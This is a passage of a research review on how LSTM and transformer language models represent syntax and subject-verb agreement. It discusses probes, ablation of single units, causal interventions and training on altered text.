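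All the probes did worse on pseudowords. A second type of probe, which learns to get the whole tree right, found on average 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that had only word vectors and positions. The structural probe's drop was smaller, but it started with only a small lead over Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's baseline, which always picks the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead in the correlation with true tree distances shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

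The probes had therefore relied partly on cues from familiar words. But the drop in performance doesn't show how much syntax the models encode, since the probes had never seen vectors for pseudowords in training. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that a fair test would also train the probes on sentences with pseudowords, but they had too few pseudowords to do this. They also point out that the probes' target is easy, because a tree without labels or directions can link five words in only 125 (5³) ways, and some of these are far more common than others. With labels and directions, there are more than a billion ways.

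### Distance and variety of words

Tree-reading probes also get a good part of their score from links between nearby words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three transformers with sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points.

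The probes did worse when another noun came between the subject and the verb. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to link the verb to both nouns, and they produced more wrong trees than correct ones. They made more errors when the nouns were both singular or both plural, perhaps because the verb's form helped rule out the wrong noun when the two differed. Overall, the probes still recovered syntactic links far better than the models' vectors did without a probe.

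Word predictability had little effect on the probes' results. This can be reconciled with the pseudoword results, because a pseudoword gives the model much less information than an unexpected real word, whose vector still reflects its usual behaviour.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each of 42 kinds of syntactic link separately, in five transformers. For BERT, they could predict most of the differences from three properties:

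score ≈ 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 m + 0.163 s

A score of 1 means the probe found every link of that kind. The logarithm of the distance has mean m and standard deviation s. Doubling all the distances lowers the predicted score by 0.252 × ln 2, or about 17 percentage points.

H measures the variety of the head words, the words on which others depend. Unlike ordinary entropy, it treats similar words as partly the same. Two equally frequent heads with no similarity have an H of 1 bit, but if their similarity is 0.8, H is only about 0.15 bits. Each additional bit of H lowers the score by about 8 points. A probe can therefore get a high overall score from short links with a narrow range of heads, where memory for words and short sequences would work best.

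Vigneaux and colleagues see the effect of variety as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. The limit could equally be in the probe, since one linear map may not suit many dissimilar heads even if the model treats them all correctly. None of these tree-reading results comes from an LSTM, but the same biases would affect a probe trained on one.

### Nonsense sentences and brain recordings

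An LSTM with a vocabulary of whole words cannot distinguish one pseudoword from another. In *From Language to Language-ish*, Hashemzadeh, Kaufeld and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem with a network that builds each word's vector from its letters and passes it through three LSTM layers. They trained it on a million sentences of Dutch Wikipedia to predict the next word. They then compared its states with EEG recordings, rather than annotated trees. The recordings came from 27 Dutch speakers who listened to three kinds of material.

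| Material | Example | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary sentences | "Lange mannen bouwen huisjes en de lieve honden brengen planken", which is about tall men who build little houses and sweet dogs that fetch planks | Words and structure |
| Pseudoword sentences | "Lalve wanzen botren raasjes en de reeve rorden brargen sponken" | Structure and function words |
| Word lists | "planken mannen huisjes honden de en bouwen brengen lange lieve" | Words |

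The researchers trained a regression to predict the LSTM's state from the recording of each word. They tested it on two new words by checking whether the predicted states matched the real ones better when paired correctly than when swapped. Guessing would be right half the time.

For ordinary sentences, the three layers scored 58, 60 and 57 per cent. For pseudoword sentences, the first two scored 57 per cent, and the third was not reliably above chance. No layer scored above chance for the word lists. Decoding from the letter-based vectors that feed into the LSTM layers failed for all the materials, so the result depends on how the network combines each word with the earlier ones.

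Brain recordings from ordinary sentences could also predict the LSTM's states for the matching pseudoword sentences, with scores of 56 to 58 per cent. The paired sentences share no content words, so the identity of those words cannot explain the link between brain and network. This comparison again keeps the structure and changes the words, while the word lists do the reverse.

The brain and the LSTM may share something other than syntax, however. All 80 sentences had the same order of word classes, so a signal for "adjective at the start" or "noun after a verb" would be enough. The pseudowords also kept Dutch endings, such as the "-en" of "mannen" and "wanzen", which a network that takes letters as input can recognise. The speaker read both kinds of sentence with normal intonation but not the word lists, which is another reason why the recordings from the lists were different. A stronger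 test would use sentences that differ in structure but have the same order of word classes. The effect is also small, even though the researchers averaged the recordings over all the listeners to reduce noise.

### Encoding without use

Suppose that a probe passes every control and can read from an LSTM's state whether the subject is plural. The network may still ignore this when it predicts the verb. Its output layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W to get the scores for all the words. If the plural lies along a direction v, changing h by an amount a along v changes the scores by

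W(h + a v) − W h = a W v

If W v is close to zero, the change has almost no effect on the next-word prediction, even if a probe can decode v accurately. The information could still affect later predictions if the network's gates and cell carry it forward in another form. A probe learns its own weights and doesn't use W, so its accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

Probes can also miss structure that a network encodes. For example, a probe based on one shared direction would give only weak evidence of a word-specific code like Houghton and colleagues' γ.

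These limits also apply to the recent transformer studies. Acevedo and colleagues removed syntactic information from stored vectors but did not test whether the model then wrote different sentences. Vigneaux and colleagues state that nobody has yet proved that models use the syntax structural probes find.

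## Single units and interventions

An intervention can show whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its state. Researchers change one part of the network's internal state while it processes a sentence, then check whether its prediction changes. If removing some information causes agreement errors, the network was relying on it. If the prediction stays the same, the network either does not use the information or has another copy elsewhere.

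Networks sometimes leave decodable information unused. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes an LSTM that read Basque sentences in both directions and filled in missing word endings. Even when it predicted the wrong ending, its state largely contained the information needed for the right one. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a clearer case in small transformers that learned to close nested brackets. Probes could decode nesting depth from the models' vectors, but removing the directions the probes found hardly affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1.

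### Removing one unit at a time

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched the 1,300 units of Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM for those that encode grammatical number. They wrote sentence templates and filled them with random words from short lists, such as 20 nouns for people and 15 verbs, to make 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

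They then set the activation of one unit to zero, repeated the whole test, restored the unit and moved on to the next. Removing unit 776 or unit 988 had an unusually large effect. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where removing the unit lowered the score by less than 10 points.

| Sentence | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100 | – | – |
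| The boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet the guy | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets the guy | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet the guy | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Without the relevant unit, the network's accuracy is close to chance when an attractor comes before the verb, but still high when the verb directly follows its subject. No other unit had this effect consistently. On Linzen and colleagues' sentences from Wikipedia, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, so the unit also matters in ordinary text. Removing the singular unit changed accuracy on those sentences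 by less than 10 points.

Lakretz and colleagues replicated their main findings in networks with other starting weights and settings.

### One sentence through the gates

An LSTM's gates let a single unit hold the subject's grammatical number while the network reads other nouns. The figures below trace unit 988, which stores a singular subject as a negative value, through the sentence "The boy near the cars greets the guy". They are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues measured. The last column is the old value × the forget gate + the new material × the input gate.

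| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | New material | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | | | | 0.20 |
| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.89 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −1.14 |
| the | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −1.13 |
| cars | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −1.10 |

At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears the cell, while the input gate opens and stores the singular number. At "near", the forget gate is open, so the cell keeps its value. The input gate is still slightly open, and Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

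At "cars", the new material points towards the plural, but the nearly closed input gate lets in hardly any of it. If the forget gate had dropped to 0.05, as it did at "boy", the cell would have ended at about −0.04 and the network would have lost the singular.

The network predicts the verb after reading "cars", and the output gate now opens. At a value of 0.9, the gate passes on 0.9 × tanh(−1.10), or about −0.72. The unit's output weights are negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones. If they are −1 and 1, the unit adds 0.72 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.72 from the score of "greet". This difference of 1.44 raises the probability of "greets" relative to "greet" by a factor of about four.

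Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. In this sentence, its input gate stays mostly shut at "boy", because the subject is singular, and again at "cars", because that noun is not the subject. The gates must therefore get information about which noun is the subject from elsewhere in the network.

### A unit that follows the subject's span

Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that encode sentence structure. They labelled each word with the number of phrases still open at that point in the syntax tree. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count reaches 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Later words tend to be deeper in the tree, so the researchers chose a sample of 4,033 words in which depth and position were uncorrelated.

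A regression on the activity of all units predicted the count well, with an R² of 0.85. A few units had unusually large weights. Removing these units together reduced agreement accuracy in sentences with an attractor more than removing random sets of the same size did, although the difference narrowly missed significance in one condition.

In one of them, unit 1150, activity rises at the subject, stays high until the main verb and then drops sharply. This happens whether the subject and verb are separated by adverbs, a prepositional phrase, a relative clause with its own verb, or two intervening nouns and verbs.

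The connections between the units suggest what this activity does. An LSTM computes each gate from a weighted sum of its inputs, including the previous activity of every unit in the layer:

forget gate of 988 = σ(w × activity of 1150 + all other inputs)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight w is strongly positive for the forget gates of both number units (8 and 11 standard deviations above the average connection) and strongly negative for their input gates (16 and 7 standard deviations below). While unit 1150's activity is positive, it therefore pushes the number units toward keeping their stored values and blocking new input. When its activity turns negative at the end of the span, it pushes them toward updating.

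The behavior of unit 1150 is the best evidence so far that an LSTM language model uses something like sentence structure. The templates contain random words, so the tendency of certain words to occur together can't explain why the unit's activation rises and falls at the same points across sentences. The unit also stays active through the verb of a relative clause, so it doesn't simply stay active until the next verb.

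However, the evidence linking unit 1150 to the number units comes from the weights, not from an intervention. Removing certain other units individually brought accuracy down to chance, but removing unit 1150 did not, perhaps because other units can perform the same function. A direct test would suppress unit 1150 midway through the sentence and check whether the number units then encode the attractor's number.

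### Units that only remember the last noun

The network still handles "The boy greets the guy" without units 776 and 988, so it must also store number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then tested it on later words. They scored it from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect, 0.5 for chance and 0 for always giving the opposite number. The score stayed fairly high until the article before the attractor, then fell to zero at the attractor because the other units had switched to the new noun's number.

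Ten of these short-range units have output weights that separate singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten made the network worse at the easy sentences. The LSTM's verb thus depends on both a crude rule, agreement with the latest noun, and a more selective memory for the subject.

This may explain some of the errors with attractors. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units are nearly always right, even when the network chooses the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units sometimes outweigh the long-range ones, but did not test this.

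### Correcting the state after the subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already used probes on the same English LSTM to find where information about number is lost. They trained the probes to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural from the hidden state, the memory cell and the gates of each layer. Probes on the second layer's memory cell did best. Averaged over the words of a sentence, their accuracy was 91 per cent when the LSTM chose the correct verb and 65 per cent when it chose the wrong one.

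They then took sentences with the attractor three words after the subject, trained a separate probe at each position, and tested every probe at every other position. Probes trained at the subject did poorly on later words, while those trained between the subject and the verb worked at most positions in between. The network therefore seems to store number in one form when it reads the subject and in a more stable form afterwards.

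In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. The errors came partly from the LSTM encoding the subject's number weakly from the start.

This told Giulianelli and colleagues where to intervene. They stopped the network right after the subject, used a probe to predict the verb's number, and calculated the error E between this prediction and the correct answer. They then changed the state slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

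h_new = h − 0.5 ∂E/∂h

They applied the same correction to the memory cell and to both layers, and let the network read the rest of the sentence normally.

| Gulordava and colleagues' English sentences | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonce | 70.7 | 75.6 |

After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the uncorrected LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The correction, made several words before the verb, lowered the probability of "suggest" and hardly changed that of any other word. The network's overall prediction quality also stayed about the same.

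The LSTM therefore uses the grammatical number that the probe detects when predicting a verb, even in nonce sentences. However, the gains are small in absolute terms, with three more correct sentences out of 41 originals and 18 more out of 369 nonce sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues also did not report pushing the state towards the wrong number, which should cause errors if the explanation is right.

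The correction relies on knowing the right answer, so it doesn't show how the LSTM finds the subject on its own.

### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

The English templates don't show how the network finds the subject either. The subject is always the first noun in the sentence and refers to a person, while the noun after "near" is usually something like a car, which is an implausible subject for a verb like "greet". A network could store the grammatical number of the first noun, or of the noun that fits the verb's meaning, and still pass every test.

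Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, largely filled both gaps using Italian sentences whose nouns all refer to people. They studied Gulordava and colleagues' Italian LSTM and 19 others that they trained on the same text from different starting weights. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit used the same kind of gates to store grammatical number. In seven of these, a single unit stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs.

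Number information was slightly less concentrated than in the English LSTM. Removing one unit never reduced accuracy to chance, but removing two did on average when the subject was plural and the attractor was singular. Removing more units made the networks usually choose the singular verb, which suggests that singular is their default. As with number, only a few units carried grammatical gender across an attractor.

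Because the network has so few number units, Lakretz and colleagues predicted that it could not track two subjects at once if both were separated from their verbs. While the units store the number of the outer subject, they cannot also store the number of the inner one. The network should then fail on the inner verb, even though the outer subject is further from its own verb. Four types of sentence, given here in English translation, test this prediction.

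| | Inner subject next to its verb | Inner subject separated from its verb |
|---|---|---|
| One subject after the other | The son says that the boy loves | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| One inside the other | The son that the boy observes avoids | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

In the first row, "says" completes the first pair before the second subject appears, so the units can be reused for the second pair. The LSTM made almost no errors on these sentences. Its main number unit returned to about zero after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number, even with an attractor after it. This rules out a simple memory for the first noun.

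The network also did better than chance on the outer verb of both nested types. It handled the inner verb of "The son that the boy observes avoids", though with many errors, presumably because the short-range units could carry number over that short distance. On the inner verb of the longest type, it did worse than chance when the two subjects differed in number. It usually gave "loves" the number of "son" instead of "girl", as the prediction implies.

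Sixty-one Italian speakers read the same kinds of sentences one word at a time and looked for errors. They also missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. On the inner verb of the longest type, they did only just better than chance (p = 0.028), whereas the network did worse than chance. Separating the inner subject from its verb increased the network's difficulty with subjects that differed in number, but did not significantly increase people's.

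The participants practised on 40 sentences in each session and got feedback on every answer, whereas the network had no practice on the task. This may affect the comparison, because *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites work by Lampinen in which people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met difficult structures, even after training.

Transformers show this failure too. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) tested four transformers. The models were nearly perfect on the inner verb when it came right after its subject, but adding three words between the subject and verb brought accuracy below chance. Transformers have no memory cell to fill up, so a shortage of number units may not fully explain the LSTM's failure. A more direct test would be to fill the number units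 artificially in a sentence with only one subject.

These results fit a network that tracks one subject until its verb arrives, across several kinds of intervening material. Such tracking depends on structure and goes well beyond matching familiar words. But a full grammar would treat the inner and outer clauses alike, and this mechanism does not. The evidence also comes mostly from a few fixed templates, and Lakretz and colleagues did not look for syntax units in the Italian networks. In English, an object relative without "that" would be a harder test for unit 1150.

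### Shared units in transformers

Besides subject-verb agreement, English has agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these books") and between a pronoun and the noun it refers to ("the girls saw themselves"). A network that represents agreement in general might use the same units for all three.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, looked for units shared across syntactic phenomena in seven transformers, using the 67 kinds of sentence pair in BLiMP. For each kind, they selected the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Removing these units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma.

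The three kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their selected units with one another, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other constructions. Two sets of this size would share about 1 per cent by chance.

Some of this overlap may have little to do with agreement. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped a noun or verb for another that kept the sentence grammatical, and selected the units that responded most to the change. Of these units, 13 per cent were also agreement units, not much less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement. The researchers conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to syntax, but the small difference suggests that many of them also respond to a change of words. The study also didn't test whether removing the units for one kind of agreement causes errors in another. Such errors would be the strongest evidence of a shared mechanism.

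Other studies edit a direction in the model's vectors, which can involve many units at once. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied a single direction for subject-verb number in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. For a direction a of length 1, a full reflection reverses the state's value along a and keeps everything else:

h_new = h − 2(h · a)a

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such directions work across fifteen languages in four transformers. It used the method that had revealed partial sharing between English constructions with a gap. A direction that changed the verb's number in one language also did so in others, and the same was true for pronoun gender and gaps. The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax.

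The sentences were close translations of one another, so a direction might have matched translated words instead of grammatical number. Boguraev and colleagues therefore tested the directions for number and gaps on continuations that had not appeared in training. The directions still worked within and across languages. They had much less effect when the researchers paired the sentences with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car".

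### Edits that follow structure

None of these controls separates sentence structure from word order. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) separated the two in GPT-OSS, an open transformer from OpenAI. They approximated the model's internal vectors as sums of parts, each standing for a word in a particular role, such as "popular" as an adjective that modifies the object. To move the adjective, they subtracted the part for its old role and added one for its new role. They then checked whether the model responded as if it had read the changed sentence.

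The crucial test uses pairs of edits like these.

| Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian |
| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian |

Both edits move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, but they change its place in the structure differently. The first moves it from a phrase inside the subject to the object, while the second moves it from the object to a phrase inside the object. If the model stored only word positions, each edit should also work on the other sentence.

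With prepositional phrases, edits worked 94 to 100 per cent of the time on the sentence they were made for and at most 7 per cent of the time on the other. With relative clauses, edits worked at least 98 per cent of the time on the intended sentence, but those made for the other sentence still worked 0 to 61 per cent of the time. The model therefore used structure in both cases, but structure was much less completely separated from word order for relative clauses.

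A transformer can also store different information at different points in the text. In seven models, McCoy and colleagues found that the vector at the full stop after a complex sentence fitted a description based on word order better than one based on syntactic roles. They also edited gated recurrent networks, which are similar to LSTMs, with near-perfect success, but those networks had learned only to copy and rearrange lists of letters. Applying the same pairs of edits to an LSTM language model could test whether the stored grammatical number belongs to a subject or to a position in the sentence.

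## Networks trained on altered language

Researchers can test which cues a network learns from by controlling its training text. Removing a unit from a trained network can show what the network uses, but not what it learned from. Ordinary text contains several cues at once, including words that often occur together, function words, word order and sentence structure. If researchers remove one of these cues and the network still learns agreement, it did not need that cue. They can also write a text that fits two rules equally well and see which rule the network follows on new sentences where the rules differ.

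If an LSTM learns agreement from text altered so that word co-occurrence gives no cues, then LSTMs can learn agreement without those cues. But an LSTM trained on ordinary English may still rely on them.

### Word classes in place of words

Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, applied this idea to Linzen and colleagues' original task, predicting whether the next verb is singular or plural. They used about 24 million examples from Wikipedia and kept only the 100, 10,000 or 100,000 most common words. They replaced the rest with tags for word class, which also marked number for nouns and verbs. With the smallest vocabulary, "the students in the program" might become "the [plural noun] in the [singular noun]".

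The LSTM did worst with a vocabulary of 100 words, and better with 100,000 than with 10,000. The researchers had expected the smallest vocabulary to make the task easier, because it shows grammatical number plainly and hides most distracting differences between words. A convolutional network, which detects patterns in short stretches of text, also did worst with 100 words, but its results with the two larger vocabularies were mixed.

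Bernardy and Lappin suggest that the networks build up syntax from how individual words are distributed and do not learn it efficiently from explicit labels. They add that the networks may use word meanings to choose a verb form.

The tags also discard some grammar. Verbs that need an object would get the same tag as verbs that don't, and that difference helps a reader work out where a clause ends. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the LSTM needed the words' meanings.

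Bernardy and Lappin also trained an LSTM language model, using the 100-word vocabulary. When they compared the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of the actual verb, it did much better than Linzen and colleagues' language model and Google's. Almost no content words remained, so words that often occur together can explain little of this success. But their test sentences may have been easier, because they could also contain intervening nouns with the same number as the subject. The vocabulary also left only four verbs to inflect: "be", "have", "state" and a single tag for all the others. They did not train a language model on a larger vocabulary, so the finding that more words help applies only to networks trained directly on agreement.

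### Words as a shortcut or as a route to structure

The benefit of a large vocabulary has two possible explanations. The network may predict "bark" after "dogs" because the two words often occur together, without using an agreement rule. Or typical noun-verb pairs may help it learn which noun controls the verb, after which it can apply the rule to any noun. Only in the second case should the network succeed on noun-verb pairs absent from its training data.

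Hobbs and McCoy tested such pairs in the small transformers described earlier, which learned agreement best when a verb's subject was moderately predictable. They separately varied two sources of difficulty, whether the noun-verb pair was new and whether the other nouns differed from the subject in number.

| | Other nouns have the subject's number | Other nouns have the opposite number |
|---|---|---|
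| Familiar pair | Near 100% at every level of predictability | Poor when subjects are unpredictable, near 100% when they are predictable |
| New pair | High at first, falling once subjects become too predictable | Near 100% only at intermediate levels |

When subjects were unpredictable, the networks learned which nouns were plural but not which noun the verb had to agree with. They learned the pairs when subjects were very predictable, but could not generalize beyond them. Succeeding in the last cell requires both kinds of knowledge.

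At the best setting, α = 1.4, a verb's most common subject fills about 40 per cent of its subject positions. Hobbs and McCoy drew the other nouns in the sentence evenly from the same 30 candidates, so the same noun appears in each other position only about 3 per cent of the time. The network can use this difference to locate the subject. Real speech has a similar skew. In 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from adults talking to children, the best-fitting α for the 100 most frequent verbs was 1.43.

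Replacing words with tags would erase this contrast, so Bernardy and Lappin's result fits the second reading. The result does not confirm that reading, because their LSTMs were given the correct answer for many sentences with attractors during training and could learn from those which noun determines the answer. Hobbs and McCoy trained their networks without any such sentences. However, their language had only 40 nouns and 40 verbs, and they did not test an LSTM, although their sentences would be easy to reuse for one.

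Results from natural text are less encouraging. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed from English Wikipedia every sentence with a noun phrase between a subject and its verb, along with deeply nested sentences. A small transformer trained on the rest scored only 56 per cent on constructed agreement pairs, even though the text kept all its usual word partners. This doesn't quite test Hobbs and McCoy's idea, because the filter also removed sentences where the intervening noun had the same number as the subject. Those were the sentences in which word partners could help in Hobbs and McCoy's experiment.

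Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether a transformer can carry a rule over to new words. They first trained it on text that included the informative sentences, then froze its main layers and continued training on filtered English without them. The informative sentences raised final accuracy by 5.5 points. When every word or word piece received a new identity in the second stage, so that the grammar was the same but the vocabulary was new, the gain shrank to 0.8 points. When 1,000 of the old items were kept, the gain was 5.8 points. In this transformer at least, knowledge of structure was of little use in a new vocabulary without some familiar words.

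### Two rules for forming a question

Agreement experiments usually leave some direct evidence for the correct rule in the training text. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, removed it completely for another part of English, the formation of questions. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" A learner could reach this question by two rules:

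- The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front.
- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.

The hierarchical rule turns "My walrus that will eat can giggle" into "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the linear rule turns it into the ungrammatical "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

The researchers generated 120,000 training sentences from an artificial fragment of English with a vocabulary of 66 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should repeat it or turn it into a question. Sentences with a relative clause on the subject appeared only in the repetition task, so the networks saw such sentences but never the questions that would show which rule was correct. The grammar combined nouns, verbs and auxiliaries freely, so the tendency of certain words to occur together cannot explain the choice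 of either rule.

These networks were encoder-decoders, not language models. The encoder converted the statement into a vector, and the decoder generated the output from it. McCoy and colleagues compared simple recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and LSTMs, each with and without attention. They trained 100 networks of each kind from different starting weights.

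LSTMs without attention got 99.9 per cent of new sentences of the familiar types exactly right. On the withheld questions, no architecture got more than about 13 per cent completely right. The researchers therefore looked only at the first word of the output, which shows the auxiliary the network moved. Most LSTMs, with or without attention, chose the first auxiliary almost every time. Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary.

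The starting weights mattered too. One LSTM with attention chose the main auxiliary almost perfectly, while most others with the same architecture and training did not. Results from a single LSTM could therefore have suggested either that this architecture learns to choose the main auxiliary or that it does not.

Even when the networks chose the correct first word, they often got the rest of the question wrong. In 24 per cent of all outputs, the GRUs with attention moved the second auxiliary but deleted the first, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim". They moved and deleted the correct auxiliary in only 3 per cent. Children often leave an extra auxiliary behind, but the study of children that McCoy and colleagues cite never found them deleting the wrong one.

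A linear classifier could recover the main auxiliary from the LSTM encoder's final state, so the LSTMs' preference for the linear rule did not come from a failure to represent that auxiliary. The classifier could also recover the sentence's fourth word, which has a fixed position but no fixed grammatical role. In the GRU with attention, the classifier did well on the main auxiliary but poorly on the fourth word. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this architecture generalised better because it ignored information about linear order.

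A second version of the language replaced "can", "could", "will" and "would" with forms of "do", which agree with their subjects. All six architectures then chose the main auxiliary more often. The researchers tested only sentences in which both auxiliaries matched the subject's number, so the networks couldn't identify the main auxiliary by checking agreement. Training on one rule that depends on structure made the networks more likely to follow another, which is hard to explain if they learned each pattern in isolation.

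A network could still have relied on function words. Every relative clause in the language began with "who" or "that", so it could choose the right auxiliary by skipping the one in the clause those words introduced. This makes the GRU's success weaker evidence of abstract syntax, but does less to explain the LSTM's failure. The language was also very regular, since the subject was always the second word and no relative clause contained another. The more varied sentences of real English might lead an LSTM to learn the hierarchical rule, or might make the linear rule easier to keep.

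### Giving an LSTM a stack

A learner that follows the hierarchical rule has to store the subject while it reads the relative clause and retrieve it afterwards. Parsers often do this with a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) tests whether adding a stack makes networks prefer the hierarchical rule.

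An ordinary stack either adds an item or removes one, which leaves nothing for gradient-based training to adjust gradually. One of their stacks therefore blends the possible outcomes:

new stack = p(add) × stack with a new item + p(keep) × unchanged stack + p(remove) × stack without its top item

The network computes the three probabilities at each word, and they add up to 1. The other design tracks many possible sequences of additions and removals at once, much as a parser might keep several analyses of an ambiguous sentence open. In some networks, the stack's contents also fed directly into the current prediction, not only into the processing of the next word.

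DuSell and Cotterell trained the networks as language models on statements, each followed by the matching question or repetition. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each network assigned to the correct output for familiar sentence types and to the two auxiliaries as the first word of a withheld question.

| Network | Familiar types, whole output | Main auxiliary | First auxiliary |
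|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.3 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| LSTM with blended stack | 0.2 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| LSTM with many-analysis stack | 0.2 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| The same, with direct connection | 11.8 | 50.5 | 45.4 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| Transformer with many-analysis stack | 99.9 | 73.2 | 26.8 |

These LSTMs had not learned the training task, so their even split between the rules may not reflect neutrality. A network that encodes only which two auxiliaries occurred in the statement would give the same result. DuSell and Cotterell therefore exclude from their main comparison every network that scored below 90 per cent on the familiar types, which rules out all the LSTMs on all of their tasks.

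DuSell and Cotterell think their LSTMs failed because an LSTM has to compress the whole statement into a fixed-size state before copying it. This can't be the entire reason, because McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs without attention, which had 256 units, also passed the statement through one vector and copied it almost perfectly. DuSell and Cotterell limited each network to about 200,000 weights. Three LSTM layers of d units need roughly 24d² weights, so each layer had about 90 units. The networks' smaller size or the different training method may have made copying too hard.

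The LSTMs' results on the other tasks conflicted. For German questions, the plain LSTM gave the main auxiliary a probability of 99 per cent. It might have identified that auxiliary from surface cues alone, because German relative clauses stand between commas and put their own auxiliary last. When it had to change a past-tense sentence to the present, it made the verb agree with the nearest noun 46 per cent of the time and with the subject 4 per cent. The LSTM had mastered neither task (it scored 23 and 1 per cent on familiar types), and neither result can establish a general preference. It is still unknown whether a stack would help an LSTM that had first learned to copy.

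### English made unnatural

An LSTM might do well on English because its architecture suits the kinds of structure found in human languages. If so, structures that no human language has should be harder for it to learn. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, retrained Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM on three distorted versions of its 90-million-word Wikipedia corpus. In each version, they inserted a marker at a random point in the sentence and changed what followed.

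| Training text | What follows the marker | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | (no marker) | 79.3% |
| Reversed | The rest of the sentence in reverse order | 79.3% |
| Repeated | One random word 23 times, then the rest of the sentence | 73.2% |
| Shuffled | Each remaining word swapped for another according to a fixed list | 75.6% |

In the reversed version, "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog (marker) apples likes barks". The network has to match "barks" to "dog" across words that belong to a different clause. The test of the repeated version used 23 copies of the wrong verb form, as in "The dog (marker) bark bark ... barks". A network that copied the grammatical number of the nearest word would fail. It had to remember the subject's number and count to 23.

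No difference in accuracy was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the LSTM lacks a bias towards the structures of human language. But the test could easily miss a moderate preference for natural English. The percentages match averages over four networks and the 41 English test sentences discussed earlier, so the 6-point drop for repeated words amounts to two or three sentences per network.

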